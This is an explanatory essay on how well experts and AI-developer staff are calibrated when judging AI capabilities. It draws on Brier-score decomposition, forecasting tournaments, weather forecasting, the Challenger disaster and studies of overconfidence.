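# How well calibrated are experts about AI capabilities, and does familiarity help?

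## What calibration means and how it is measured

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), their answers were the main evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, an outside organisation that tests what AI models can do, agreed with the conclusion, but based its view on its own test results and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It thought the survey proved little, partly because it doubted that people give calibrated answers to such questions.

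Such answers matter because several AI developers have promised to add safeguards, or at least assess a model further, once it reaches a capability threshold. This is a set level of dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Tests can sometimes show whether a model has reached the threshold, but Anthropic's models had already reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work. When tests can't settle the question, somebody has to give an opinion, and people disagree about whose opinion to take. Some would ask those who know the subject or the model best, while others suspect that closeness makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Still others trust the procedure for asking, or would replace opinion with measurement wherever they can.

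Opinions need to be stated as numbers before they can be checked. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff thought that an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he apparently took this to mean better than 30%.

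Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, points out that one outcome cannot show whether a 10% forecast of rain was right. Rain would be some evidence against the forecaster, but only many such forecasts can show whether she is well calibrated.

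People are overconfident when their probabilities are too extreme, or their ranges too narrow, for how often they are right. The term doesn't refer to enthusiasm for AI. An engineer who gives each of a series of developments a 2% chance is overconfident if a fifth of them happen, even if he considers himself a sceptic. Researchers measure overconfidence by comparing how sure people were with how often they were right. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, did this for 494,552 forecasts of world events by 2,860 people. They found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%, with the widest gap where people were surest.

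Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who said "30%" every morning would be calibrated but would lack resolution, which is how well a person's probabilities separate what happens from what does not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that on a set of improbable questions, a forecaster who gives every question the base rate (the share of such things that usually happen) will be better calibrated than one who tries to work out the answers.

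### The Brier score

The usual way to grade calibration and resolution together is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. Statisticians call the score "proper" because a forecaster can't expect to improve it by stating a probability other than the one she believes.

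Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation step by step. Forecasts with the same stated probability *p* form a group, and *q* is the share of that group that came true. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome in the group is *q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term, averaged over all groups, is reliability. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second term, averaged over all groups, equals *b*(1 − *b*) minus the average of (*q* − *b*)², where *b* is the share of all the questions that came true. The quantity *b*(1 − *b*) is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and is largest when half of them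 come true. The average of (*q* − *b*)² is resolution, which measures how much the groups differ in the share of forecasts that came true.

Suppose an engineer answers ten questions about whether a model will have some capability by December. He gives each of them 20%, and five come true. Each of those five costs him (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each of the other five costs 0.04, which makes 3.4 in all, or 0.34 per question. By the split, reliability is (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Resolution is 0, because he put everything in one group, and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So the score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.34, as before. Two colleagues who answered the same ten questions differently would have done better:

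| Answers | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% for five, of which four come true; 20% for five, of which one comes true | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The colleague who said 50% throughout had no idea which capabilities would arrive, but still scored better than the engineer. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general rule that a useful forecast scores below its uncertainty term, which requires resolution to exceed reliability. The engineer's forecasts fail this test because they scored 0.34 and the uncertainty term was 0.25.

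Miscalibration is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If events a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen 50% of the time, and those she gives a 5% chance happen 10% of the time, anyone with her record can adjust her forecasts. But if she gives every question the same probability, no adjustment can recover which events are more likely, because her answers don't contain that information.

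If a person states 90% ranges for a series of quantities, such as next year's scores on various tests, about nine in ten of the ranges should contain the true value. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow and the person is overconfident, and if all of them do over a long series, they are too wide. A range also has to be narrow enough to be useful, since a range from 0 to 100 on a test marked out of 100 will always contain the true score. Small samples can mislead here too, because a perfectly calibrated person who states ten 90% ranges has about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the true value.

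### Three kinds of question

How soon anyone can do these sums depends on what the question was.

If a question asks when a capability will arrive, organisers can score it by setting a deadline ("by the end of 2027") and waiting, usually for months or years. Open-ended dates are harder to score. If someone's 90% range for an arrival runs from 2027 to 2035, an arrival in 2026 shows at once that the range was too late, but nobody can tell that it was too early until 2035 has passed. A record that counts only what has already arrived will therefore overrepresent capabilities that came sooner than expected. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also warns that even a proper scoring rule no longer rewards honest forecasts when questions are ambiguous or organisers mark some answers wrongly.

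Other questions are about whether an existing model already has a capability. In principle this can be tested within days or weeks, but a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that fails may only have needed better instructions or tools, and drawing out a model's ability takes skill. Anthropic's question to its staff was partly of this kind and partly a forecast, since it allowed three months and modest improvements to the software around the model. Seven months after the risk report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, described even that model as far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. This fits what the staff said about Opus 4.6, but it is weak evidence that they were right, because it is also the company's own judgement.

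The hardest questions to score ask how much a model would help a person cause harm. The term for this is uplift: how much better or faster people do a task with the model than without it. Anthropic made a judgement of this sort about its model Claude Fable 5.1, which it thought could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Nobody wants to wait for an attack to find out whether that is right, so researchers run a trial on a stand-in task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The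 consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. (The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers.)

A forecast of the trial's result is easy to score once grading is finished. The forecast that matters for safety is about real attackers, who have more than two days and need more than a written plan. The trial provides only indirect evidence about them.

### Three kinds of familiarity

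"Ask the people who know" is similarly ambiguous, because people can have at least three kinds of relevant knowledge. Subject knowledge is knowledge of the field in question, such as a virologist's knowledge of viruses, and doesn't require any experience with AI. Hands-on use is time spent working with the particular model. Inside access is a developer's employees' access to information and tools such as unreleased models, internal test results and plans for what the company will train next.

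These kinds of familiarity do not always go together, even among a developer's own staff. An employee may have inside access to a model that arrived last week but have barely used it, while an outside programmer may have spent hundreds of hours with the previous model and know nothing about its successor. METR raised this problem about Anthropic's survey. It was especially sceptical that people who have not spent much time with a model can judge the most it could do with its abilities fully drawn out, and it recommended that Anthropic report what access respondents had and for how long. A machine-learning researcher with plenty of inside access may also have no subject knowledge when asked about biological weapons.

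### When one cause decides many outcomes

Ten questions about AI are often not ten separate pieces of evidence, although all the arithmetic so far has treated them that way. Whether models will pass a hard mathematics test, whether they will find security flaws and whether they will run laboratory software by December all depend largely on how fast AI progresses that year.

When the outcomes of forecasting questions are correlated, a well-calibrated forecaster can score badly in a single year. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes there is a 20% chance of a very fast year, in which all ten capabilities on her list would arrive, and an 80% chance of an ordinary one, in which none would. She therefore gives each capability a 20% chance. If the fast year comes, all ten arrive and her Brier score is 0.64, which is very poor. If the questions were independent, this result would have a probability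 of about one in ten million, and it would be reasonable to conclude that her forecasts were bad. But because all ten outcomes depend on whether the year is fast, the probability was one in five, and her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated over many such years.

Real questions are less closely linked, but the effect is still large. Suppose fast years again come one time in five, and each capability has a 60% chance of arriving in a fast year and a 10% chance in an ordinary one. Each question still deserves a forecast of 20%. Five or more of the ten capabilities would arrive about 17% of the time, compared with about 3% if the questions were independent. So the engineer who scored 0.34 may have been badly calibrated, or he may have been calibrated and the year happened to be a fast one. We can't determine which from his ten answers.

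There is older theory behind this. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, considered a person who judges a set of interchangeable events without learning any outcomes along the way. They showed that such a person should expect to be well calibrated on the set only if she regards all the events as independent. They did not conclude that the many findings of overconfidence were invalid, though they did suggest that efforts to train people in calibration might be misplaced. (Moore and colleagues later found that about an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, but their forecasters did learn outcomes, on 344 varied questions.)

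Questions can also be linked through the forecaster. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that a person who is unsure of her own calibration can never treat two events as independent. If she finds that her estimate on one question was too low, she has learned something about her habits and should adjust her other answers too.

This problem also affects comparisons between people. After one fast year, everyone who leaned towards fast progress will beat everyone who leaned towards slow progress on all ten questions, which will look like ten separate successes. Asking more people, or more questions about the same year, does not help. It does help to use outcomes from several years and questions that depend on something other than the general pace of progress.

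### Rare events

Safety decisions often depend on small probabilities, which the available track record can't test. Suppose one expert gives a 1% probability to each of 100 unrelated dangers, another gives 0.1%, and none of the 100 happens. The chance of that was 37% if the first expert was right and 90% if the second was. The result therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two and a half to one, even though the estimates differ by a factor of ten. With 1,000 unrelated cases, the two experts would be fairly easy to tell apart, since about ten events would occur if the first was right and about one if the second was. Nobody will ever have that many unrelated outcomes on whether an AI model enables a catastrophe, but seismologists can work on that scale. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates events with a probability of 0.1% over 2,000 to 20,000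 cases, and recommends checking in advance whether the expected data could distinguish the forecasts.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between probabilities near zero. If the true chance is 0.1%, saying 1% instead worsens the expected score by less than 0.0001. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 100 questions, half of them coin-flips and half with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flips scores about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin-flips gets a better score, about 0.1, even though the first would be more useful for warning of disasters.

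*The problem with the Brier score* gives an even starker example, in which an event has a true chance of 10% and a forecaster who says 0% gets a better expected score than one who says 25%. The paper concludes that the score cannot be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts. That goes a little far, since a forecast of 10% would beat both, but a safety team would choose the 25% forecast over the 0% one. A logarithmic score fixes this fault because it gives an unlimited penalty for saying 0% to something that happens, but it still cannot be calculated where outcomes are missing.

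### Superforecasters

Many studies of AI forecasts compare domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the subject, with "superforecasters". The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions about topics such as the price of oil, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe, and IARPA graded them by Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, the team of the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won the tournament.

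Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and grouped them in elite teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that some of the experts consulted expected this to fail because the winners had been lucky and would soon drop back towards the average. The winners did not drop back, and in the second year the averaged forecasts of five teams of twelve beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Mellers and colleagues also report that the small differences between the superforecasters' probabilities were meaningful, since rounding them to the nearest ten percentage points significantly reduced accuracy.

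A superforecaster is a person with a strong record on questions about world affairs that resolved during a tournament. The label doesn't mean that the person knows about AI. It also doesn't identify a separate type of mind, as the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out, because 2% of the entrants in any contest will finish in the top 2%, and the project gave those people a name. The label is still somewhat informative because superforecasters stayed accurate the next year on new questions.

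## The case that people close to a subject judge it best

The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters by their forecasting scores, regardless of what they knew about the subject. The more traditional approach is to ask people who work on the subject. Someone who wants to know whether a new AI model can write working attack software would start with the engineers who trained it and the security specialists who have spent weeks trying to get it to write some.

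The argument for asking people close to a subject is mainly that they have more information. An AI developer's engineers often see a model's test results months before the company publishes them, and it may never publish some of them. They also know why earlier attempts failed, and may know what the company plans to train next and with how much computing power. Suppose a model scores badly on long programming tasks. An outsider sees only the low score, but an engineer who has read the failed attempts may know that most of them failed because of a faulty tool, which a colleague has since repaired. She then has good reason to expect a much higher score next time.

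Experienced people may also know things they can't easily explain. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it, but researchers identified the signs they had been using by going through particular cases with them. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a well-read outsider would have missed them.

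A defender of this view can concede that insiders are imperfectly calibrated and still claim that they have better resolution than anyone else, which matters more because other people can correct for poor calibration.

### Weather forecasters

The best evidence that professionals can be well calibrated comes from weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the field as the only one with very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers have checked in detail.

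Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) review the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities*, including rain forecasts made across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. In more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of only three percentage points. For the third period ahead, the gap was five points. The forecasters also gave fewer high probabilities for the later periods, which suggests they recognised that they knew less about them. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for daily high and low temperatures as well as for rain.

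Knowledge of meteorology doesn't seem to have been enough to produce these results. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City put probabilities on 1,095 forecasts of rain or snow, and their probabilities were too high across most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have been hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. The meteorologist Allan Murphy thought later forecasters did better partly because they had practiced with probabilities for years. He also pointed out that their forecasts came from their daily work, while some of the earlier ones came from experiments. If he was right about practice, an AI developer shouldn't expect calibrated probabilities from engineers who know its models thoroughly but have never written down a probability and checked it later.

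The weather results also lack a comparison with people outside the profession, and outsiders sometimes do well. In a study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, described in the same review, 150 Israeli university students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as his meeting Mao at least once. The students were not experts on foreign affairs and had no experience of giving probabilities, but their answers were close to the observed frequencies across most of the range. This is much weaker evidence than the rain forecasts because the 1,921 answers all concerned the same 15 events, but it does show that good calibration is possible without subject knowledge.

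### Does knowing more improve calibration?

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in experiments published in 1977 as *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* In most of the experiments, people chose between two answers and then gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right.

Two of the tasks were nearly impossible. In one, people guessed from children's drawings whether the artist was European or Asian. In the other, they predicted from stock market charts whether each share would be up or down three weeks later. They got 53% of the drawings and 47% of the shares right, about the same as chance, and their confidence had no visible relation to their accuracy.

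A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. Two groups each studied ten handwriting samples, then judged whether similar samples came from Europeans or Americans. The group whose study samples were correctly labeled got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group whose study samples had no labels, which got 51% right.

But calibration did not keep improving as people learned more. On general knowledge questions, the people who knew most were underconfident when the questions were easy, and those who knew least were overconfident when the questions were hard. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared 16 experiments and parts of experiments in which the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence rose with knowledge, but not by enough, so people were overconfident at the bottom of the range and underconfident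 at the top. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that calibration was probably best where people got about 80% right.

This makes it harder to rely on experts for AI safety decisions. Developers mostly need opinions on questions they can't settle by testing, and those questions are likely to be hard even for insiders. If the pattern carries over, insiders will tend to be overconfident on them, though perhaps less so than people who know even less.

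One could still hope that experts have a better sense of where their knowledge ends, because they have thought about the whole subject. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this on psychology graduate students, who answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things. The students got 76% right on both halves, and they were no better calibrated on psychology. So subject knowledge seems to have helped calibration only by helping people get more answers right. (The students were at the start of their careers, and the result might be different for people with decades of experience.)

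*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and reports mixed results. Experts were less overconfident in general and more confident in their correct answers. But both groups had low resolution, and experts were at least as confident as non-experts when they were wrong. This should worry a safety team, because an expert who wrongly believes that a model can't do something may sound just as certain as one who is right.

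In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst (2023) argues that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong people's judgements were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. Overconfident experts may therefore have reasoned sensibly from what they knew. Still, someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how wrong the experts are likely to be.

### When experience produces good judgement

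By the early 1990s, some psychologists had concluded that experts were impressive and others that they were hardly better than novices. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Researchers who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at experts in subjects such as physics, where the material stays the same.

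James Shanteau sorted professions by evidence of how well their members perform. His list of good performers included astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. His list of poor performers included stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly.

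Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments that exposed errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for studies of professionals whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but they agreed on two conditions. The work must contain regular patterns, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler give much the same conditions in a later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*. On this account, the political experts Philip Tetlock studied did poorly at long-range forecasts because the events were too irregular for anyone to learn to predict. Kahneman and Klein also warn that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has met the conditions.

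Some AI work meets both conditions fairly well. An engineer who predicts a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can check her prediction within hours or days. Scores often rise in a fairly regular way as developers use more computing power. Developers also test many versions of a model during training, so she could make hundreds of such predictions a year. She would have to write them down in advance, as weather forecasters do, or she could easily persuade herself afterwards that she had expected the result.

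Finding out whether a model could do a colleague's job is much harder. It takes months, and even then people can disagree about the answer.

Catastrophic misuse meets neither condition. Nobody has a long series of AI-assisted attacks to learn from, and the existing feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. AI developers could have the opposite problem. If staff judge a model dangerous and no attack follows after the company adds safeguards, they can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. If they judge it harmless and there is no attack for a year, they will probably feel that they were right, even though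 a year without attacks is also the most likely result when the risk is real but small.

An engineer may deserve a lot of trust on one question about a model and very little on another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and auditors who are good with hard figures may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The danger is that people will trust an engineer on biological weapons, where she has had no practice, because she has a good record on benchmark scores. In Klein's experience, though, engineers and weather forecasters typically resist requests for judgements outside their field.

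### The Space Shuttle

A famous case for listening to engineers is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

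The shuttle's flight record could not have settled the disagreement before the accident. All 24 earlier flights had come back safely, which had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. Judging the risk required looking at the hardware. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

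NASA went on to fly 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of 1.5%. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of exactly two losses would have been 24%. At 1 in 100,000 it would have been about one in a million. The managers' figure was therefore hopelessly wrong. But the record can't show that the engineers were well calibrated, since two losses would have been just as likely at a risk of 1 in 50. (These sums treat every flight as equally dangerous, although NASA made changes after each loss.)

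The case supports asking engineers directly instead of relying on what managers tell their funders. Feynman thought that either NASA's managers were trying to reassure the government to protect their budget, or they believed their own figure and had almost no idea what their engineers thought. An AI developer's leaders may also want to reassure investors or governments, and may be out of touch with the people who test the models.

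It is less clear that the people closest to the hardware gave the best answers. Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines alone:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

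Among the engineers, those who built the engines were the most optimistic and the outsider was the most pessimistic. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. At about 500 seconds a mission, that meant a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers hadn't solved. This made Rocketdyne's estimate of 1 in 10,000 look much too low. Later flights didn't show which estimate was right, because neither of the two shuttle losses came from the main engines, and 135 flights without such a loss are compatible with both 1 in 300 and 1 in 10,000. An AI company's engineers are in much the same position as Rocketdyne's, since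 they too are judging their own employer's product.

This case is weak evidence for other reasons too. Feynman did his interviews after the accident, when a risk of 1 in 100 was easier to believe. The case is also famous because the engineers' fears came true, and warnings of disasters that never happen get less attention. And an outsider could have reached a similar figure by counting past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that with special care the rate might fall a little below 1 in 100.

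### Repeated tasks and new models

The main reply to this view is that its best examples come from repeated tasks. Forecasters predict rain every day and nurses see many sick babies, but each AI model is new only once, and the question is often whether it can do something that no earlier model could. Kahneman and Klein accept that experience can leave people unprepared for new situations. Their example is firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its structure. Years of ordinary fires give them no chance to learn how such a building will behave.

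Defenders can answer that a new model is rarely that unfamiliar. Developers train successive models by similar methods and run many of the same tests on them. An engineer who has followed several models through training has seen something close to a repeated task, even if the next model turns out better than all of them. She is also well placed to notice if the next model behaves differently, and Klein regards the ability to recognise unusual cases as a mark of real expertise.

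This answer works best for gradual improvement on familiar tests, and it helps little with a dangerous capability that no earlier model had. Kahneman and Klein think that even experts are poor at noticing when their own judgement is shaky, so an engineer might report that a model is behaving strangely and still be far too sure of what it can't do.

A better answer is that outsiders must judge the same new model with less information. If nobody has experience with a question, insiders' lack of practice is no reason to ask someone else. This argument is reasonable as long as the extra information does no harm. But if the information makes insiders more confident without making them much more accurate, an outsider who knows only how often similar events happen could give better probabilities.

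## The case that familiarity raises confidence more than accuracy

Extra information can make people surer of their answers without making them right more often. Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, showed this with eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students, who read the history of a real man, Joseph Kidd, in four parts. The first part gave a few basic facts, such as Kidd's age and job. The later parts covered his childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each part, the readers answered the same 25 questions about how Kidd thought and behaved, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Every question had five options, so guessing would have got 20% right.

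| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 26% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| Average confidence | 33% | 39% | 46% | 53% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 7 to 25 points, and the psychologists were no more accurate than the students. People also changed fewer answers with each new part. They seem to have formed an impression of Kidd early and interpreted later facts to fit it.

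This was a single case, and the readers did little better than chance even at the end, so Kidd's history may have had little bearing on the questions. More relevant information would presumably have improved accuracy as well as confidence. Clinicians' confidence also gives some indication of their accuracy, though a weak one. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) pooled 36 studies and found a correlation of about 0.15 between the two, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match.

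Oskamp showed that confidence can rise with the amount of information, even when the information doesn't help. An AI developer's engineers have plenty of information that should improve their forecasts, such as results on closely related tests. But months of work on the model, or a vivid memory of it failing at something easy, may only make them feel that they know it well.

### Why a detailed account is convincing

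Part of the problem is that a specific story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, even though that scenario includes the first one. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

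An engineer's explanation of why a model can't do something may be convincing for the same reason. Suppose her explanation has five steps, all of which must hold, and she is right to be 90% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the whole explanation has only a 59% chance of being right.

People can also fail to notice what an account leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, and estimated what share of failures each would cause. The group that saw the full diagram put 38% of failures down to the starter, the ignition or mischief such as vandalism, and 6% down to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without those three branches, so they should have put about 44% under "all other problems",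 but they put 22%.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That is a little unfair, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing failures into the "other" category, while ordinary people moved only 16%. Still, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing from a diagram of a machine they repaired for a living. A security specialist reviewing a list of ways to misuse a model could make the same mistake, and her task is harder because nobody has years of records on how people misuse the model.

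### The inside view and the outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), distinguish two ways to make a forecast. Someone who takes the inside view imagines how the case itself will unfold, given the plan and the likely obstacles. Someone who takes the outside view finds a group of similar cases and looks at how they turned out.

Their main example is a team in Israel, which included Kahneman, that was writing a school course on decision-making. Each member estimated how long it would take to finish, and all the estimates fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on school courses, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

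The expert had himself estimated 30 months or less. He already knew enough to make a much better forecast, but he didn't use that knowledge until somebody asked him a different question. This is only one anecdote, and Kahneman chose it because it fits, but it suggests that insiders' errors may have more to do with how they reason than with what they know.

Kahneman and Tversky named the "planning fallacy", the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that similar projects have usually run late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in 1994 with 37 students who were finishing a thesis. On average the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took more than 55. In the same set of studies, people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would.

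Big public projects also tend to overrun, but not necessarily for the same reason. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reviews tests of several explanations for inaccurate forecasts. Poor data and bad models don't explain the record well, because they should produce about as many overestimates of cost as underestimates. That leaves honest optimism and deliberate lowballing by people who want their project approved. The outside view leaves less room for either, because it requires planners to start from the actual costs of past projects.

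Engineers do not always take the outside view, even when the figures are easy to get. Slovic and colleagues note that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been absolutely certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction. Someone who knew only that the dam was new would have started from a failure rate of about 1 in 300.

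For AI, it is much harder to say what counts as a similar case. Suppose the question is whether a new model can do a researcher's job. One possible comparison group is all earlier models, none of which could. Taken literally, that record implies a probability of zero for every new model, including the first one that can do the job. Another possible group is the tasks that people once thought models were years away from doing, which suggests a much higher probability. An outsider has to choose between these groups, and an engineer may well know better which one fits.

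### Narrower ranges that miss just as often

Knowledge usually improves people's best guesses, but it also leads them to give narrower ranges, as McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) found in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* when they compared 43 information technology professionals with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% confidence ranges for 40 quantities. Half were about the technology industry, such as the share of American households with an internet connection, and half were about the university, such as the share of students who came from San Diego. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education couldn't explain the result.

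On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily have been chance. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained it about as often. Experts did somewhat better on questions that asked for a quantity, with 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this was an exception, because many of the technology figures ran to millions or billions and the students made their ranges far too narrow.

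A made-up example shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose an engineer and an outsider forecast a model's scores on many tests, each marked out of 100. The errors in their best guesses follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the engineer and 20 for the outsider. Each of them also gives a range for every score and says it is 90% likely to contain the true score.

| | Typical miss | Stated 90% range | Ranges that contain the score | Range needed for 90% |
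|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 points | ±6 | 45% | ±16 |
| Outsider | 20 points | ±12 | 45% | ±33 |

The engineer's guesses are twice as accurate as the outsider's, but she makes her ranges half as wide, so both people's ranges contain the score 45% of the time. If she had used the outsider's ±12, 77% of her ranges would have contained it. Someone with a record of her past ranges could multiply her ranges by 2.7 to make them well calibrated, and they would still be half as wide as the outsider's after the same correction. This is a good argument for asking her if such a record exists.

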